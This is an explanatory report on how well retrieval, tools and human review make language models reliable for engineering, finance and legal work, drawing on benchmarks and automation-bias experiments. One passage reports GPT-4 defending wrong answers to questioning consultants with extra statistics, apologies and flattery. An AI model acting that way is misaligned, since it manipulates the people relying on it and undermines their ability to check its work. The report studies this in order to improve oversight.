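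Better scaffolding may raise a smaller model's score but still leave it low. *FinanceHarness* (2026) reports scores for four versions of the same open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, on financial research tasks. Averaged over seven topics, the model scored about 26% by itself, 30% with a basic set-up and 33% with the full scaffolding. Further training then raised its score by less than half a point.

### Legal research tools

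Lawyers have had specialised retrieval products for longer than most builders or analysts, and some vendors advertised theirs as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim on about 200 legal questions, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without access to a legal database.

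Retrieval reduced the problem but was far from eliminating it. A tool could find a real case and misstate what the court decided, or rely on a decision a higher court had since overturned. The amended debt covenant carries a similar risk, because a tool could rely on the terms from before the amendment.

These tools date from 2024 and use models that are now old. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared three legal research products with ChatGPT, which could search the web. The specialised products were about as accurate as ChatGPT but cited more authoritative sources. This helps firms because a reviewer can check an answer faster when it cites the governing document.

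### What extra training adds

Aqib and colleagues fine-tuned six small and medium-sized models on 991 questions about the Canadian building code, then tested them on another 445. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with a reference answer. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.33 to 0.52, a gain of 59%. The strongest model, Mistral Small 24B, rose only from 0.65 to 0.69, a gain of 6%. Even before fine-tuning, it scored higher than any of the other models did after fine-tuning.

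Word overlap is a poor measure of whether an answer is correct. "The door must have a 60-minute rating" shares six of its seven words with "The door must have a 90-minute rating" and would score about 0.86. Qiu and colleagues compared several automatic measures of this kind with experts' ratings of answers about Hong Kong's fire code, and found that none correlated significantly with accuracy. The fine-tuned models may therefore have learned to imitate the code's wording without becoming much better at applying it.

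Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned only the agent that recommends a method, using 150 artificial examples. Its accuracy on 20 problems rose from 40% to 65%, while a larger model without the training scored 50%. The trained agent solved six problems that the untrained version had missed, and missed one that the untrained version had solved. If the training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in eight, so the test is too small to establish the gain. Even so, this is a sensible use of fine-tuning, because the agent makes the same narrow choice each time and software can generate the training examples.

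Retrieval is usually the better choice for questions about documents. Ersoz and colleagues report that construction safety researchers who compared it with the alternative preferred retrieval because it was more accurate, more current and easier to audit.

### Does the gain shrink as models improve?

Retrieval, tools and checks can make up for something the model does badly or supply information it lacks, and their effect on reliability depends on which they do. A better model needs less help with vocabulary, formatting and planning, so teaching it those things should help less. But however much a model improves, it can't determine what a newly issued addendum requires without the document, though it may need less help finding the right page.

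The building code results fit this account, since the strongest model gained least from fine-tuning. The results for search tools fit it less clearly. With the nine task types in *AEC-Bench* weighted equally, the added tools helped Claude Opus 4.6 most, raising its score by about 18 points from the lowest score with ordinary tools. But they also helped the newer GPT-5.4 more than GPT-5.2, with gains of about 6 points and 1 point. These differences are only suggestive because each model tried each task once.

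In the finance test, GPT 5.5 started with the lowest score and gained the most, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also started below Opus and gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues tested stronger models, including Claude Fable 5, only with the finance tools. Testing them with plain web search too would show whether the gain shrinks as models improve.

Two older tests ran models without retrieval or other scaffolding. They are weak evidence of how much help current models need, because newer models have since surpassed the ones tested. In *AECBench*, nine models answered Chinese questions about building work. All scored at least 95% on technical terms, but only 35% to 63% on questions that required understanding tables in building codes, and 8% to 52% on compliance checking. In *CEQuest*, the best model, GPT-4.1, got about 75% of 164 estimating and drawing questions right, but many were true-or-false, so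 guessing alone would score roughly a third.

In tests by Liang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3 on 19 of the 23 types of task. The two models have nearly the same design and size, but R1 had extra training in reasoning. Models can now do some of what firms once needed scaffolding around the model to do, such as breaking a calculation into steps.

Rule-based validators and logs will probably stay useful the longest. A bank wants to confirm that a debt limit matches the signed text no matter how good its model is, and a validator gives the same result after every model update. The planning steps are more likely to become unnecessary, or even to prevent a model from finding a better approach it could otherwise find. A firm should therefore build its scaffolding so that it can remove one part at a time, and retest each part when it changes models.

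### Do the gains carry over to live projects?

Most construction evidence comes from single demonstrations by the people who built the system. In their review, Ersoz and colleagues found these far more often than tests with comparable results. The builders know which files their system handles well and can fix problems before they publish, but a contractor who buys the system has neither advantage. Ersoz and colleagues call for shared benchmarks and for studies on real projects that measure costs as well as benefits.

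The newer benchmarks address part of this objection, because anyone can run a different system on the same tasks. But vendors built two of the most informative ones, *AEC-Bench* and *FrontierFinance*. A vendor's tools will tend to suit the problems it thought worth testing, so it can benefit without cheating. Zhou, Wang and colleagues also argue in *EngiBench* that most existing benchmarks miss the uncertainty, context and open-endedness of real engineering.

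Benchmarks also tend to leave out the questions that cause disputes. Qiu and colleagues asked experts to rate models' written answers to 100 questions, then dropped 32 questions on which the experts strongly disagreed. Liang and colleagues changed a question about a university building to one about a primary school, because Chinese rules conflict over whether a university counts as a school. Both decisions make the test fairer, but an engineer designing the university still has to deal with the conflicting rules. That engineer needs a clear account of the conflict, which can't be scored on a multiple-choice test.

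Scores also depend on the format of the test. The proprietary models in the Hong Kong test got about 80% to 90% of the multiple-choice questions right. Experts also rated written answers from five models, and the models' average accuracy scores ranged from 57 to 66 out of 100. On the experts' scale, an answer that omitted critical information scored 60, and one with made-up content scored 30. The experts rated every model higher for clarity than for accuracy, so a well-written answer could mislead a reader. Some raters also scored more harshly because they knew an AI had written the answers.

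Real work involves difficulties that these tests leave out. In the structural test, the written problem already stated how each load and dimension varied, which an engineer would normally have to work out. The system also couldn't handle structures that need separate simulation software, as many do in practice. In the finance test, all the evidence was public and the requests excluded predictions, whereas a lender works with private accounts and has to judge whether a borrower will repay.

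Tests can also understate what a firm would achieve. A contractor can tune its search tool to its own document formats, and staff can ask a follow-up question when an answer looks incomplete. In *AEC-Bench*, the agents had to finish without help.

For now, the evidence supports adding retrieval, tools and checks mainly at levels 1 and 2, where a person reads the source or checks the whole output. At level 3, a score of 59 out of 100 on finding conflicts, or a failure probability that is too low by a factor of 19, would be unacceptable without much better checks. No agent in these tests could order materials or change a client's records, so the tests offer little direct evidence about level 4.

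A firm can get better evidence from its own closed projects. It could take 30 jobs where it already knows which door ratings were right and which conflicts led to claims, and remove any later documents that reveal the answers. Staff who didn't build the system would then test the same model with and without each retrieval step, tool and check. They would repeat each test several times, including with reworded questions, and count the jobs the system gets entirely right every time, the questions it declines and the minutes people spend checking. If the full system does no better than the model with a search tool and a calculator, the firm can stop paying to maintain the rest.

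## Can human review catch the errors that remain?

Human reviewers catch some of a model's errors, but in several experiments wrong AI advice also led professionals to make mistakes. Whether the model is still worth using depends on how much time it saves, how many errors get past the reviewer and what each one costs. Few firms measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

Much of the existing protection depends on human review. Responsible charge requires an engineer to control the work, and bank supervisors look for a person who can approve or stop what a system does. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities to make sure bankers adequately oversee work handed to AI. Yet only one in five banks uses tools to formally monitor whether human review of generative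 AI works, according to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*. In a McKinsey survey cited in Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*, 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said employees review all of its output before use.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by ordering the 45-minute door because the model recommended it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine didn't flag, such as an addendum the model left off its list.

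The best trials of professionals using LLMs come from medicine. In 2025, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases, along with diagnoses from ChatGPT-4o that they were free to ignore. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the scores average all six cases, the gap on the three cases with errors was probably about twice as large. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone.

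An experiment with management consultants does include that comparison. Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, sets out the results:

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

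GPT-4 is an old model, and current models would probably do better on this task. But the consultants couldn't tell that the task was a bad fit for GPT-4, and a firm using a newer model on harder work could have the same trouble.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany make lending or hiring decisions with an AI's advice. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI discriminated. A biased recommendation can look reasonable by itself, and the bias may show only across many applicants, so a reviewer who sees one file at a time will have difficulty noticing it. The result matters less for a misread debt limit, which a reviewer can check against the signed agreement.

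Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A document tool that is right 98% of the time would build trust in much the same way.

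### How far the experiments apply to firms

Some of the research exaggerates automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that many studies finding this bias paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks quickly. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker bias or none. The physician trial suggests that experts are still vulnerable, but the size of the effect depends on the task.

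Results in law are more encouraging. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), law students did six realistic tasks with and without AI tools. The tools raised productivity by 50% to 130% on most tasks. When students used a product that searches legal sources, their work contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, according to Law Quadrangle (2025). The trial doesn't show whether this was because the students checked the output well or because the tool's output was good, but either would benefit a firm.

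Lawyers don't always check AI output carefully, despite the risk of a fine. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US court decisions in 2024 that involved a lawyer and AI hallucinations, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Nobody knows how many filings used AI, so these counts don't give an error rate, but they do show that requiring a lawyer to sign a document doesn't guarantee that someone reads it.

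Reviewers can also be too suspicious. Auditors who feel that AI threatens the adequacy of their skills discount good AI-based advice, according to Gies College of Business (2026). In a bank, such staff would redo correct covenant extractions, wasting the time the model was supposed to save.

None of these experiments tested engineers checking drawings or analysts checking covenants. They are most relevant to level 2, where a named professional checks everything. They are also a good reason for a firm to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch rather than assume a rate.

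### What helps reviewers

Reviewers check more when checking is easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Linking each answer to its source passage makes checking easier. The University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* describes a tool that links each legal disclosure requirement to the matching passage in a company's report, and lets the auditor go from either one to the other.

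Checking the tool's links won't reveal a passage the tool never found. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71. Seven errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions from the paper. Litvak didn't test people, but human reviewers also have trouble noticing what's missing. So for the debt covenant, the analyst should get a list of amendments from the bank's deal file and compare it with the amendments the model used.

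Checking an answer against the source document is more reliable than asking the model whether it is sure. Researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who were using GPT-4 on a business case. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that when the consultants questioned GPT-4's answers, it often defended them with more statistics, apologies and flattery.

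Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the model's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first deferred to it more. But if an engineer works out every door's rating independently, the model saves no time. A firm could require independent answers for a random tenth of the doors and for those where an error would be most dangerous.

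This method should also make it easier for an engineer to admit uncertainty. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice said "I don't know" less often, and the answers they gave instead were more often wrong. For the stair door with three ratings, "I don't know, ask the architect" may be the correct answer.

Warnings about particular answers can help too. A follow-up trial gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, which the researchers derived from three other models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The trial can't show which of the two cues helped. A green light could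 do harm when all the models make the same mistake.

A stated accuracy rate helps a reviewer only if it is true for the work being reviewed. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer checking AI-written financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when it was told the true error rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it checked far less, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. People may respond differently, but a vendor's claim of "97% accuracy" gives them the same reason to check less.

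Incentives and feedback help people catch more AI errors, but not all of them. In an experiment by Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School, a 20-cent bonus and instant feedback raised the share of wrong AI answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Reviewers at work rarely get instant feedback. A wrong door rating, for example, may not be discovered for months.

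Firms can test human review by planting errors in the model's output. A manager changes a few ratings, records which ones, and afterwards tells the reviewer which they missed. This gives the reviewer a reason to stay alert and lets the firm estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch. The test should include deletions as well as wrong values, and the manager has to remove every planted error before anyone uses the file.

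### What review costs and what gets through

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, such as door ratings or covenant terms, and 2% are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the 20 errors misses six. At three minutes per output, the review takes 50 hours. Doing the work by hand at ten minutes per output would take about 167 hours.

These numbers are illustrative, but the ratio of review time to working time is realistic. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, or 27% as long. Lijo points out that if someone reviews every output, the review time limits how much time a firm can save, however fast the model is.

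People working without AI make mistakes too. If they get 0.5% of outputs wrong, they make five errors per 1,000, so the firm in this example saves about 117 hours in exchange for one extra error. Using the model pays if

cost saved per task, after review > [p(1 − d) − q] × L

where p is the model's error rate, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, q is the error rate of unaided people and L is the loss per error. In the example, the bracket is 0.02 × 0.3 − 0.005 = 0.001. If each task saves $20, which values staff time at about $170 an hour, the model pays as long as an average error costs less than $20,000.

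The result is very sensitive to the catch rate:

| Share of errors caught | Errors that get through, per 1,000 | Break-even loss per error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | $4,000 |
| 60% | 8 | About $6,700 |
| 70% | 6 | $20,000 |
| 75% or more | 5 or fewer | None, because unaided people make at least as many errors |

Replacing the 40 wrong fire doors in the earlier example cost $120,000, or $3,000 a door. Using the model saves money in every row if each error affects one door, but if one wrong rating goes into an order for all 40, the model saves money only when the reviewer catches at least about 75% of errors. Injuries in a fire would cost far more than replacing the doors.

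At level 3, staff might check only 50 of the 1,000 outputs. The saving per task rises to about $28, but about 19 errors get through, and the break-even loss falls to about $2,000. These figures assume staff correct only the errors they find in the sample. A firm that checks the whole batch when the sample looks bad would do better.

A more accurate language model may not reduce the number of errors that reviewers miss. If p falls to 1% and reviewers still catch 70% of errors, only three remain. But reviewers may check less carefully as errors become rare, and if they then catch only 40%, six remain, as before. In Lijo's model, even a sensible reviewer who weighs checking time against the cost of errors checks less as the language model improves, and the rate of missed errors stays the same until the output is good enough to use unchecked.

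The rule also leaves out several things that matter to a firm:

- **Correlated errors:** The average loss may look acceptable, but one mistake repeated across 50 projects could bankrupt the firm.
- **Insurance:** The rule uses one loss for both kinds of error. A firm whose policy excludes generative AI might have to pay for an injury that its insurer would have covered if a person had made the mistake.
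- **Reputation:** Clients may forgive an ordinary slip more easily than an invented citation.

### Stating review capacity as a number

Samsami argues that a firm shouldn't count "human review" as a control unless it states how much output its reviewers can check and compares that with how much they receive. An auditor should be able to test the ratio.

In the example, 1,000 outputs a week need 50 hours of review. If the firm gives one engineer ten hours for it, the engineer has 36 seconds per output. A procedure that calls for full professional review would not reveal this shortfall. If the firm writes down the time available per output, it can see that it has to cap the model at 200 outputs a week, find more reviewers or admit that it is working at level 3.

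By the same calculation, a level 4 agent is hard to supervise. A person with ten hours to watch 1,000 changes also has 36 seconds for each, and some changes will take effect before the person looks at them. None of the experiments above tested a person monitoring an agent as it worked, so they didn't measure how many errors that person would catch. If a firm required approval before an agent changed a fire rating or sent a default notice, those actions would at least get ordinary review.

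The firm can't tell from review time alone whether the review works, so it also needs a catch rate, which takes more work to measure. If a reviewer finds 21 of 30 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 85%, which covers nearly every row of the table above. If the reviewer finds 70 of 100, the interval narrows to about 60% to 79%.

This is a burden for a small firm, which may have nobody free to plant errors. Lawyers have a similar problem. An American Bar Association opinion lets them check less once they have tested a tool, but *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer who can't run such a test must either verify everything or accept significant risk.

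The objection applies much more to measuring the catch rate than to stating review capacity. A small architecture practice that produces 20 outputs a day needs an hour of review each day, and can record that in one line of its quality plan. To measure the catch rate, it could plant five errors a month and have 60 results after a year, though it should restart the count if the model or the reviewer changes. Professional bodies could reduce the cost by publishing sample schedules and contracts that contain known errors.

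Small firms will find it hardest to justify dropping review altogether. In Lijo's example, where a missed error takes ten hours to fix, a firm must check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error before it can safely stop checking. A practice that produces 20 drafts a week would need more than four months to do this, and the vendor might replace the model before then.
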